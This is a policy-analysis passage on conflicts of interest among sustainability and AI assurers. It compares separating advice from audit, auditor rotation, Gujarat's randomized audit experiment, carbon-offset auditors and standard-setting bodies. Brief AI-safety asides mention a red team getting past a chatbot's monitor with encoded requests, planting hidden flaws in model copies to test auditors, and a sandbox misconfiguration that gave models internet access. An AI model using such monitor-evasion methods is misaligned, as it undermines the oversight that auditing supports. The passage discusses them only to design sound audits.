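Partnerships with AI developers also create a conflict of interest. According to North America Outlook's *We're Innovating and Redefining How Work Gets Done*, KPMG has an alliance with Anthropic, and the two will build AI assurance into the design and operation of the systems they develop together. Anthropic is due to hire an outside safety auditor under the White House accord. The IESSA, which doesn't cover such audits, forbids an assurer to have a significant business relationship with any client, whether or not the client is a public interest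 entity. A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify KPMG from auditing Anthropic because of the alliance.

### "Pre-audit" services in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor but sets few limits on what else the auditor may sell. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that the city's rules exclude anyone who helped build or use the hiring tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. A firm that had only helped the employer organise its hiring data could probably still act as auditor.

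Groves, Metcalf and colleagues found that the people they interviewed for *Auditing Work* sold different services. Some carried out the audit and wrote the report. At least three offered a "pre-audit" service to prepare the employer, for example by improving how it collected data. Five gave further advice on reducing bias or other problems, and two certified that somebody else's audit had been done properly. Some sold more than one of these services.

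The interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor should give advice. One said that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Two others thought advice was incompatible with independence and refused to call themselves auditors. They preferred to help employers prepare for audits, which also paid better than auditing. Two interviewees pointed out that American law already bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

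Some employers had gone further and treated an internal review by another department as the audit, arguing that this department was independent of the one using the tool.

The researchers concluded that the law had created a secondary market in responsible-AI services, and that in many cases these services were becoming the main business. They considered preparation essential, but wanted future laws to distinguish it clearly from the audit. The comment about better data supports that view. An employer with incomplete hiring records needs help repairing them before anyone can calculate a reliable impact ratio, but that help can come from a firm other than the one that signs the report.

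### Ways to separate advice from assurance

Lawmakers could separate the two services more or less strictly:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains | Effect on the supply of assurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban: an assurer sells no advice to anyone | Self-review, and pressure from consulting fees | Dependence on assurance fees, and familiarity | Large, because every firm has to choose one business |
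| Client-by-client ban: an assurer sells no advice to companies it is assuring | Self-review of current advice, and pressure from that client's current consulting fees | Earlier advice, and the hope of consulting work later | Small |
| Cooling-off period: a firm waits before changing roles | Judging recent advice, or selling advice soon after an audit | Old advice that still shapes the system | Moderate, because a firm can return |
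| Disclosure: the firm reveals its other services and fees | Hidden conflicts | The conflict itself | Almost none |

Certification bodies already face an almost full ban on combining the two. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids them from consulting on those systems. Separating advice from certification seems workable for AI. For example, KPMG helps clients comply with ISO/IEC 42001 but obtained its own certificate from Schellman, a separate certification body.

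A full ban would be harder to sustain for audits of advanced AI developers, because few people have the skills. Suppose only eight firms could do the work. Under a client-by-client ban, a developer that took advice from three of them could still choose its auditor from the other five. Under a full ban, all eight would have to choose between advice and assurance. If five chose advice because it paid better, only three would be left to audit every developer.

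Money is less of an obstacle, since an advanced AI developer could easily pay a separate firm for advice. A small employer in New York has less to spend, but the impact ratio is a simple calculation that many firms could do once the data is in order. The shortage of experts is a good argument against a full ban, but not for letting a firm audit a safety framework it wrote, unless no other competent firm is available.

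Disclosure takes little effort, and the IESSA requires public interest entities or their assurers to publish information about fees. But readers then have to decide how much less to trust the assurer's conclusion. Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers don't lower their trust enough even when assurance is limited, and they may find it harder still to know how much to lower it if the assurer also earned, say, $2 million from consulting.

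For AI, the best compromise seems to be to ban firms from advising and auditing the same client, with a cooling-off period before and after each audit. The first period would stop a firm from checking advice it had just given, and the second would make it harder for the client to reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract. Two years might be long enough for a hiring tool that its vendor rebuilds every few months. A safety framework can last longer, so anyone who helped write it should probably stay out of its audit for as long as the developer uses it.

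Some AI assurers in the UK may get a code of conduct before legislators act. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that a government-launched consortium is developing a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. The code could adopt the IESSA's distinction between reporting a weakness and building the remedy. If a red team got past a chatbot's monitor by writing requests in code, it could then tell the developer how it did so, but another firm would have to audit any new monitor the red team helped build.

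## Assurers chosen and paid by the company they check

A firm that sells no advice can still have a reason to go easy on a client, because the client picks it, pays it and can replace it. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's assurer stood to lose an expected $5,000 a year in profit by refusing a clean conclusion, even if it did no tax work. If it hoped to keep the client for ten years, the expected loss would be $50,000. A firm known for refusing may also find it harder to win other clients.

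A company's choice of assurer can affect the result even if every assurer gives its honest judgment. Suppose the reporting rules don't make clear whether a manufacturer should count emissions from two leased depots, and three assurers disagree. The first would leave out both depots, for a total of 96,000 tonnes. The second would include one, and the third would include both, for a total of 100,000 tonnes. If the manufacturer asks about the depots before it signs a contract, it can hire the first assurer and publish the lowest figure.

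The main counterargument is that a large assurer has more to lose from a public scandal than from one unhappy client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers some evidence on each side. In the Indian audit market it studied, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more. But it also cites research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency appeared to have more business at stake.

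### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when the client loses control over its auditor. The High Court there had introduced yearly environmental audits in 1996 for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

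The scheme already had many of the safeguards that reformers usually ask for. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate, and the regulator could void its reports for other plants. The regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit and cut off its water and electricity.

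Yet nobody involved trusted the results. The regulator thought the audits too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to have the requirement scrapped, complaining that the regulator never followed up on the reports. Low prices suggested that auditors were skipping much of the work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

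The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one:

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
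| Fee per audit | Negotiated, 24,000 rupees on average | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that affected the auditor | A 20% chance that another team would repeat the readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

For the back-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges did not audit such plants themselves, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

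Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the ordinary system and found 56% of readings within the legal limits. The auditors had reported about 85%. Duflo and her colleagues conclude that ordinary audits falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just under the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

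The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors under the reformed system still reported particle levels just under the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were less likely to report compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the reformed system probably did not simply attract more honest auditors.

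About six months after the last audits, plants under the reformed system also polluted less than those under the ordinary one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's usual practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. An AI developer might similarly ignore an honest report that had no consequences.

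More government inspections had less effect. In an overlapping experiment, retired officials from the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results that showed no statistically significant fall in pollution.

Duflo and her colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reforms cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They warn that the cost estimate leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and that the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors in a permanent scheme.

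### Four reforms in one package

Every plant under the reformed system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no back-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Back-checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and so would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

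Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at plants under the reformed system declined during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay for all these plants at the same time, so something else might have caused the jump.

Rotation, recertification and penalties applied to both groups throughout, but these safeguards had not kept ordinary audits honest. Rotation may also fail to keep sustainability assurance honest, because the company still chooses and pays its assurance firm under the IESSA's rotation rule.

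### Auditors of carbon offsets

Carbon offsets provide evidence from a market closer to sustainability assurance. A developer might protect a forest or hand out efficient cookstoves, then sell credits, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. The developer chooses and pays an auditor to check the project, and a registry issues the credits. Verra runs the largest voluntary registry.

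In 2025, Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, examined the auditors of 95 Verra projects that earlier research and reporting had shown to overclaim. In replies to critics that REDD-Monitor reproduced in *Caveat emptor*, they said that 21 of 33 Verra-approved auditors had taken part in at least one of the projects' 305 audits. This was 64% of the approved auditors still active in December 2024, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Giles told Mongabay (2025) that this finding was evidence of a structural problem.

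The researchers deliberately chose known failures. If only two or three auditors had approved them, Verra could have dealt with the problem by removing those firms. The study shows that many more were involved, but it gives no error rate because it leaves out the projects that auditors judged correctly. An auditor with one bad project out of 500 counts the same as one with ten out of ten. A large auditor might well have worked on one of the 95 even if it was more careful than most.

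Verra objected that the study had picked 95 failures from 2,485 registered projects and relied on other people's findings about them. By its own count, four auditors were responsible for most of the flawed validations, the checks that approve a project's design. It blamed the cookstove failures on alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive, and said it had suspended four auditors over the rice-growing projects.

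Verra also defended having developers pay for audits. It argued that those who want certification usually pay for them, and asked, "Who else would?" In its view, oversight matters more than who pays, and it pointed to accreditation, its staff's review of every audit and a scorecard for auditors that it introduced in 2024.

Coglianese and Giles answered that they had never presented the 95 projects as typical. They thought the reasons for each failure didn't matter, because auditors had approved credits that the projects should not have received. They also noted that Verra had not denied the auditors' conflict of interest, and that Verra had its own conflict because its fees depend on the number of credits.

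The two counts are compatible, since 21 auditors could have worked on the projects while four did most of the flawed validations. In that case, removing those four would help but wouldn't solve the whole problem. Verra is right that an auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud without being biased. Its argument about oversight is weaker, because if its staff reviewed the audits of these projects before it issued the credits, that second check failed too.

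By contrast, the auditors' trade association said that the body running the programme was responsible for the integrity of credits. Buyers who had read that auditors guaranteed the credits would have expected auditors to share that responsibility.

### How AI companies choose and pay evaluators

AI companies have more control over their outside evaluators than Gujarat's plants had over their auditors, because most of the testing is voluntary. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body's account of how its members use outside assessors, recommends such assessments "where appropriate", and the developer usually decides when that is.

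Brundage and colleagues describe how the arrangements worked in January 2026. Companies and evaluators negotiated each contract privately, including what the evaluator could see and publish. Evaluators rarely had access to a model for more than a few weeks before its release, and often had only a few days. Some companies didn't name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for instance, often mentioned outside testing without saying who had done it.

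OpenAI has disclosed more. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it named the US and UK government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. According to Stan Ventures' summary of its terms, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing power, and payment doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI also reviews drafts before publication. It says it does this to keep out proprietary or risky information, not to influence the conclusions.

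Fixed payment is a sensible rule, but an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract if its report is harsh. It could also lose access to the company's models. A carbon auditor that loses a client can look for another project, but only a handful of companies make the most advanced models. Even an evaluator that takes no money from them might therefore soften a report to make sure it sees the next model early.

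Donations can replace fees from the companies being checked. AVERI, the non-profit that led the work on AI Assurance Levels, relies on donors. Its early backers included philanthropic funders, individual employees of AI companies, and the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI systems and could gain business if audits became common. Brundage and colleagues write that organisations that assess AI generally depend on both philanthropy and payments from AI companies. According to a proposal in Tech Policy Press, philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small for the work needed.

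Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by autumn 2026, but questions remained about the evaluators' independence. Brundage and colleagues had wanted to see progress by the end of the year towards other ways of paying assurers. Instead, each of the six companies in the White House accord is due to hire its own auditor by then.

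### Assigning assurers to AI companies

A government agency would be best placed to assign assurers, because a law could require companies to accept its choice. In the United States, the Department of Commerce would be a natural candidate if the FRONTIER Act passed, since it would already license the organisations that verify the largest developers. Congress would have to amend the bill, which lets developers choose their own verifiers. The Frontier Model Forum could probably start assigning assurers sooner, but then its member companies would be choosing their assurers as a group.

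A simple lottery would suit AI less well than it suited Gujarat, where dozens of firms could take the same measurements. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI in January 2026. Many of the organisations doing this work also specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. An agency could instead pick a lead assurer at random from the firms able to manage a whole audit, and let that firm hire the specialists. The developer could object to a firm with a conflict of interest or poor security, but couldn't choose the replacement.

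The draw would cost little. The larger expense would be the time each new assurer spent learning how the company works. For markets with this problem, Duflo and her colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A single three-year term might be a good compromise, because the assurer could use what it had learned but couldn't win a renewal by pleasing the company.

### Paying from a common pool

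The Tech Policy Press proposal would have AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the first money. If six developers each spent $3 billion a year on AI and paid in 0.1% of it, the fund would receive $18 million a year, or $3 million for each developer's audit. That is well above $1 million, the low end of the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit.

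Finding the money is therefore easier than finding someone suitable to control it. If companies ran the fund, they could cut its budget after a critical report. A compulsory levy administered by a regulator would prevent this. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay, since they need to know how risky an AI system is. But an insurer loses only up to the limit of its policy, so it has less reason to investigate the risk of a catastrophe that would cost far more.

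Verra argues that carbon auditors have to negotiate their fees because every project is different. AI audits probably vary even more, so a flat fee would not work. The fund could set a rate for each assurance level and number of models, and pay extra if the assurer found something that needed more investigation. If the fund set the rate too low, as Gujarat did, an assurer might run thousands of cheap automated tests and leave out the experts.

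A fund also wouldn't stop assurers from depending on developers for access to models and records. Assurers would need a legal right to that access, such as the one the FRONTIER Act would give the yearly auditor.

### Back-checks on secret systems

In Gujarat, two teams with similar equipment could sample the same chimney ten days apart. For a second team to repeat some of an AI assurer's tests, the developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the version the assurer tested, with the same settings and safety filters. Suppose the assurer had reported 2 dangerous answers to 300 requests, and the second team got 12 from the same requests. Chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, so the assurer would have to account for it.

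Red teaming is harder to back-check because results depend on the testers' skill. If a second team finds a new way past a safety filter, that doesn't prove the first team was careless. The agency could instead plant a fault. Duflo and her colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which a supervisor randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI developer could train a copy of its model to have a hidden flaw, and the agency could include the copy in the audit. This would work only if the developer didn't warn the assurer and the assurer couldn't recognise the copy.

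Government institutes are the strongest candidates to run back-checks. Brundage and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while its American counterpart has far less. OpenAI already works with both voluntarily, including on tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. Like Gujarat's engineering colleges, the institutes wouldn't be competing for the audits they checked. However, a government that wants its own AI companies to succeed might not welcome a bad result.

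Each additional team also creates a security risk. OpenAI disclosed that when Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, ran cybersecurity tests in a supposedly isolated environment, a configuration error gave the models access to the public internet. A back-check team could reduce this risk by working at a secure site that the first assurer already uses, provided the developer can't watch the tests.

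The second team could instead re-mark a random fifth of the recorded answers without using the model, which would be cheaper and safer. This would catch an assurer that had marked dangerous answers as safe, but not one that had avoided asking difficult questions.

Repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would be better than checking whole audits chosen at random, each with a 20% probability. With only six developers, random selection would leave a 26% chance of checking none of them in a given year. At $1 million per audit, repeating a fifth of the tests might cost about $200,000 per developer, or $1.2 million for all six, plus the expense of setting up the second team.

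### Paying AI assurers for accuracy

The bonuses in Gujarat did not raise the average fee, because the least accurate auditors in effect paid for them. An agency that back-checked AI assurers could also calculate similar bonuses for them, but this is the hardest of the four reforms to copy. The pollution in a sample has a true value that two teams can both try to measure. If an AI assurer found a danger that the back-checkers had missed, a formula that rewarded agreement with them would cut its pay for being more accurate.

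The ranking would also be crude with so few firms. If only eight could audit frontier developers, the bottom quarter would be two firms, and one unlucky result could put a good assurer among them. Paying a bonus for every serious fault an assurer finds would avoid the ranking but encourage assurers to exaggerate. The agency could limit bonuses to planted faults, where it knows the right answer, and deduct money when an assurer reports a fault it can't demonstrate.

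## Who writes the standards, and who gains from them

Back-checks can expose a careless assurer only if people agree on what a careful one would have done. Assurance standards set this out. The accounting profession wrote the standards most widely used in sustainability assurance, and its largest firms have been winning business from engineers and other rivals.

### The rival rule books

Assurers mostly choose between standards from three organisations, as Babington, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Who Will Provide Assurance for ESG Reports*, a panel discussion among standard-setters and KPMG, explain:

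| Standard | Author | What it covers | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 | IAASB | Assurance on almost anything except past financial information | Accounting firms, which already follow the quality and ethics rules it assumes |
| ISAE 3410 | IAASB | Greenhouse gas statements | Accounting firms with access to emissions specialists |
| AA1000AS | AccountAbility | Whether a company follows AccountAbility's principles, such as responding to the people it affects, and optionally its figures | Sustainability consultancies |
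| ISO 14064-3 | ISO | Greenhouse gas statements | Engineering and certification firms, which often hold accreditation based on ISO standards |
| ISSA 5000 | IAASB | All sustainability information | In principle any profession, but accounting firms have the least to change |

ISSA 5000 applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to Protiviti's *ISSA 5000*. The IAASB decided that ISAE 3410 could be withdrawn once ISSA 5000 takes effect. The United States will keep its own standards, but according to the IAASB's *Understanding International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, American accountants are bringing them closer to ISSA 5000.

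ISO meanwhile widened its own range in February 2026 by publishing one standard on how to verify sustainability information (ISO, 2026) and another on the competence and impartiality of the firms that verify it (ISO, *Sustainability information*, 2026). An engineering firm can therefore still avoid the accountants' standard unless its client or the law requires it.

### How the IAASB made ISSA 5000

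The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), a staff paper, lists the organisations the board consulted in 2022, including securities regulators, the European Commission, the Global Reporting Initiative and two groups that represent large accounting networks. It lists no group representing engineers or certification bodies. The IAASB found clear demand for an international standard, partly to stop countries from each writing their own. In September 2022 it approved a project to write a standard that all assurers could use.

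The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), a separate body that oversees the IAASB and IESBA, appoints the IAASB's members, who come from several backgrounds. SAICA's *The PIOB takes major step towards multi-stakeholder standard-setting boards in 2024* lists the members the PIOB appointed or reappointed for that year. They included a Saudi regulator, two academics, the retiring chief accounting officer of Mercedes-Benz, and partners at PwC and Mazars. None came from an engineering or certification firm. KPMG's global head of ESG assurance and methodology was also on the board, according to a PIOB (2024) announcement.

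Some seats are reserved for "practitioners", which IAASB (2026) defines as people who work for a public accounting firm or did so in the past four years. An engineer who has checked emissions figures for 20 years outside such firms would have to apply for a different seat.

Accountants also pay for most of the work. The IAASB and IESBA were committees of the accountants' federation, IFAC, until 2023, when they moved to a new foundation, IFEA. IFEA's *2024 and 2023 Financial Statements* (2025) show that IFAC provided about $19.0 million of the foundation's $19.3 million in contributions in 2024, including money from large accounting networks. The rest was an Australian government grant for work on sustainability assurance. The PIOB nominates four of the foundation's six trustees and IFAC the other two. IFEA's chair called more varied funding a top priority in its *2023 Report to Members* (2024).

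The IAASB did ask other professions for advice. It set up two expert groups, whose members IAASB (2023) lists. One had nine members from outside accounting, including people from the certification bodies DNV and Bureau Veritas. The other had 12 members representing accountants, six of whom worked for the Big Four accounting firms: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Both groups could comment on the drafting team's questions, but neither had a vote.

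The IAASB published a draft in August 2023 and received 143 comment letters in four months. According to the PIOB's *Briefing Memo for the IAASB meeting, 18-21 March 2024* (2024), 21 came from accounting firms and five from other assurers. Firms outside accounting wrote 19% of the assurers' letters, although they carry out about 41% of engagements worldwide. Another 53 letters came from professional organisations, including accountants' institutes. Canada's standard-setter, AASB (Canada) (2023), acknowledged that it had reached few assurers outside accounting in preparing its own response.

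The low number doesn't show that the IAASB ignored other professions. A small consultancy may not have had anyone to spare for a long technical draft, whereas a large accounting firm employs people to respond to them. The IAASB also ran a shorter online survey for people who rarely respond to consultations, and got 36 replies.

Much of the argument was about quality and ethics. The draft required assurers to follow either IESBA's ethics code and ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on how a firm manages the quality of its work, or rules "at least as demanding". It did not make clear who would decide whether other rules were demanding enough. The American accountants' institute, AICPA (2023), asked the IAASB to compare its quality standards with those that other professions commonly use. Some respondents wanted every assurer to follow the accountants' rules, with no alternative allowed.

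Some assurers from other professions wanted a different requirement, that engagement leaders know much more about sustainability. Like the accountants, they were asking for a requirement they could already meet. PIOB staff opposed the sustainability requirement because assurers routinely rely on experts and one person could hardly master every sustainability topic.

The final text differed from the draft in several ways:

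| Issue | Draft, August 2023 | Final standard, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules used instead of ISQM 1 or IESBA's code | Must be at least as demanding | An "appropriate authority" must have decided that they are |
| Separate conclusions on greenhouse gas statements | Stay under ISAE 3410 | Come under ISSA 5000 |
| Sustainability topics | Environmental, social, economic and cultural | Environmental, social and governance |

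In March 2024 the drafting team had suggested that a firm could also decide that its own rules were demanding enough, provided it recorded why. PIOB staff called this risky, and the IAASB later dropped the idea because firms might apply it inconsistently. The IAASB also refused to make the accountants' rules compulsory for everyone. That would have defeated the aim of a standard for all assurers, and some countries don't require those rules even of all their financial auditors. All 18 board members at the time voted for the final text.

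The PIOB followed the project throughout and published its recommendations. In November 2024 it certified that the IAASB had followed the agreed process and that the standard was responsive to the public interest (PIOB, 2024). Nobody had used the standard yet, so the PIOB could not show that assurers using it would catch more errors. The PIOB has since said that the standard will need to evolve, and it asks users to report what they learn.

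Oversight may change as well. IFAC (2026) wants to fold the PIOB into a reshaped IFEA and to find funding from outside the profession. A single organisation might be simpler to run. But if the merger came before the new funding, the overseer would be part of a body that accountants fund almost entirely.

### Open to every profession, on conditions

IAASB and IESBA (2025) describe their standards as "profession-agnostic" and also as equivalent to their requirements for financial audits. Both descriptions are accurate, because the standards are open to any profession but require every assurer to work within a system that accountants built for their own use.

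An engineering consultancy accredited under ISO rules that wants to use ISSA 5000 can either adopt ISQM 1 and IESBA's code or keep its own rules. It can keep its own rules only if an appropriate authority, such as a regulator or a recognised accreditation body, has decided that they are at least as demanding. They have to cover the same matters and achieve the same aims as the accountants' rules, but needn't match them line by line. In a country where no authority has made that decision, the consultancy has to adopt ISQM 1 and IESBA's code.

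The first route is more expensive for small firms. If a quality system costs $60,000 a year to run, it adds $1,000 to each engagement at a firm that does 60 a year, but $30,000 at a firm that does two. Large accounting firms already have such a system for their financial audits.

This gives accountants a commercial reason to favour strict rules for everyone. IFAC (2024) warned that investors and consumers would be less well protected if some assurers faced weaker requirements. The warning is self-interested, but it has some basis. MHA Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, told the UK's audit regulator that it sometimes couldn't rely on another assurer's work because that assurer couldn't show that its quality management was good enough. This created extra costs, including for the client.

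That regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), studied the market among companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized companies listed in London. Its *Assurance of Sustainability Reporting Market Study Final Report* (2025) found that 69% of engagements in 2023 referred to ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, although accounting firms carried out only 44% of all engagements. Other firms therefore used the standard in at least a quarter of all engagements.

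This suggests that the standard's vocabulary doesn't keep other professions out. However, ISAE 3000 already requires quality and ethics rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own, and the FRC reports that many firms outside accounting follow no quality management framework. Some may be citing a standard without meeting its conditions. *Comment Letter IAASB Proposed International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, from the CAQ, an American auditors' group, asked for oversight and enforcement of those conditions. Without oversight or enforcement, ISSA 5000 could in practice shut out small firms that take the expensive requirements seriously while letting in firms that ignore them.

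### The Big Four's growing share in the UK

The FRC's *Assurance of Sustainability Reporting Market Study Emerging Findings* (2024) counted 64 firms that provided sustainability assurance to FTSE 350 companies in 2022. The final report, which added another year of data, put the number at 59 in 2023. Of these, 40 had carried out only one or two engagements. Business was moving towards the largest accounting firms:

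| | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four's share of FTSE 350 engagements | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| FTSE 100 companies with assurance that used their financial auditor | 25% | 33% | 37% |
| FTSE 350 engagements that referred to ISAE 3000 | 51% | 56% | 69% |

Most of the rise in the Big Four's share came in a single year, so it may not continue at that pace. Between 2022 and 2023, 14 companies switched from another kind of assurer to an accounting firm, and six switched the other way. ISSA 5000 can't explain the change because the IAASB had not yet finished the standard.

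Most companies told the FRC that they chose an assurer mainly for quality, which they associated with expertise, experience, reputation and a global presence. But many also said quality was hard to judge, especially when hiring a new firm. A well-known firm is a natural choice for a buyer in that position, and a group of audit committee chairs said investors probably want to see one too.

Companies can also save time by using their financial auditor, and legal requirements may give them another reason to do so. Maura Hodge of KPMG told the panel that American clients wanted their auditor to check emissions once they expected to report them in SEC filings. The EU's rules cover many more topics than greenhouse gases, which favours firms with large and varied teams.

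The Big Four are at a disadvantage on price. Many of those the FRC consulted, including accounting firms, said that accounting firms tended to charge the most. UK limits on what an auditor can earn from other services may also prevent some companies from choosing their auditor for sustainability assurance.

Large companies told the FRC they could choose from three or four assurers, although smaller ones had fewer options, and the FRC did not find that the Big Four dominated the market. The worry is that concentration in financial auditing will spread to sustainability assurance if more companies buy both from one firm, because the Big Four audit most FTSE 350 companies. Some firms outside accounting already struggle to win formal tenders and get most of their work through direct appointments, often from existing clients.

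Fewer assurers would also make independence harder to protect. Suppose a multinational believes that only the Big Four can handle its sustainability report. If the IESSA's self-review rules disqualify two of them because they helped design its reporting systems, and a business partnership with the company disqualifies a third, the company has only one firm left to hire.

### Capture or competence

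Accountants had good reasons to lead. When regulators asked for a global standard in 2022, the profession already had a general assurance standard, trained staff, written methods and, in many countries, outside inspectors for financial audits. Starting from scratch would have taken years. Some research suggests that accounting firms catch more errors in sustainability reports. Hodge estimated that ordinary auditors with extra training could do 80% to 90% of the assurance work, with specialists doing the rest. But she works for a firm that sells this service, and the specialists' share may include some of the hardest errors to find, such as those caused by a faulty gas meter.

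The IAASB decided not to require outright compliance with ISQM 1 and IESBA's code, even though respondents from several groups had asked for it. If the accounting firms had simply written the rules to suit themselves, the final standard would probably have included that requirement. The case for capture rests on who paid, voted and commented. But regulators as well as accountants had reason to oppose letting firms assess their own rules, since a weak assurer could have approved its own.

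The accounting profession's influence is easier to see in the IAASB's starting point, which was the accountants' own rules. Other professions have to show that their rules are as demanding. ISSA 5000 requires a competent team, but no authority has to confirm that an accounting firm knows as much about boilers as an engineering consultancy does. If engineers had drafted the standard, they might instead have required accounting firms to prove their technical knowledge.

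### Who is writing the rules for AI

AI assurance has no single body in the IAASB's position, and the authors of its main standards have different things to sell:

| Standard or framework | Who writes it | What authors or their employers could sell |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC | AI products, compliance advice and certification |
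| ISO/IEC 42006, on the firms that certify against 42001 | SC 42 | Certification |
| European standards for the AI Act | JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | High-risk AI systems, and advice on complying with the Act |
| AIUC-1, for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision | The AI Underwriting Company | Insurance for AI agents |
| AI Assurance Levels | AVERI, with outside contributors | AVERI relies on donations, but some contributors work for evaluators that could sell audits |

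National standards bodies send experts to SC 42 and JTC 21. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which is easier for a technology company or a large consultancy than for a charity that represents people harmed by AI. Some standards bodies have a commercial interest of their own. The British Standards Institution, for example, helps write international standards and sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001. Accounting firms with people on the IAASB are in a similar position.

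The European standards have the most legal force. If the European Commission accepts one and publishes a reference to it, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. A company that persuades the committee to weaken a draft could therefore make it cheaper to comply with the law. However, the Commission can refuse to accept a standard that falls short of the Act, which is a stronger check on the content than the PIOB's certificate.

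The AI Underwriting Company has an unusual incentive to make AIUC-1 strict, because it may have to pay for the damage if it insures an agent that meets a weak standard. But it also needs customers, and a demanding standard could put them off. Its incentive to be strict would be weaker still if other insurers carried most of the risk.

AVERI's scale has a different bias, because the evaluators that helped write it would gain from audits that need more access, time and staff, much as accounting firms gain from rules that favour their methods. The AI Underwriting Company was an early backer of AVERI, so the two newest frameworks are not fully independent of each other.

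### Control over criteria and control over procedures

In sustainability, mostly different people decided what to measure and how to check it. An environmental research institute and a business association created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and the EU adopted its own reporting standards. Accounting firms strongly influenced how assurers check emissions figures, but had much less influence on the rules for calculating them.

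Leading AI developers have more control, because they write the safety frameworks that an audit may use as its criteria. Control over the criteria matters more than influence over procedures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 3% of dangerous requests. An assurer with a poor procedure who sends only 20 such requests has a 54% chance of seeing no failures, though a more careful assurer could still find the problem. But if the developer's framework allows a failure rate of up to 5%, the chatbot passes however carefully the assurer works.

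ISO/IEC 42001 has a milder form of this weakness, because each company decides how much risk it will tolerate. ISO/IEC 42006 can make certifiers better at checking whether a company follows its own policy, but it can't make the policy stricter.

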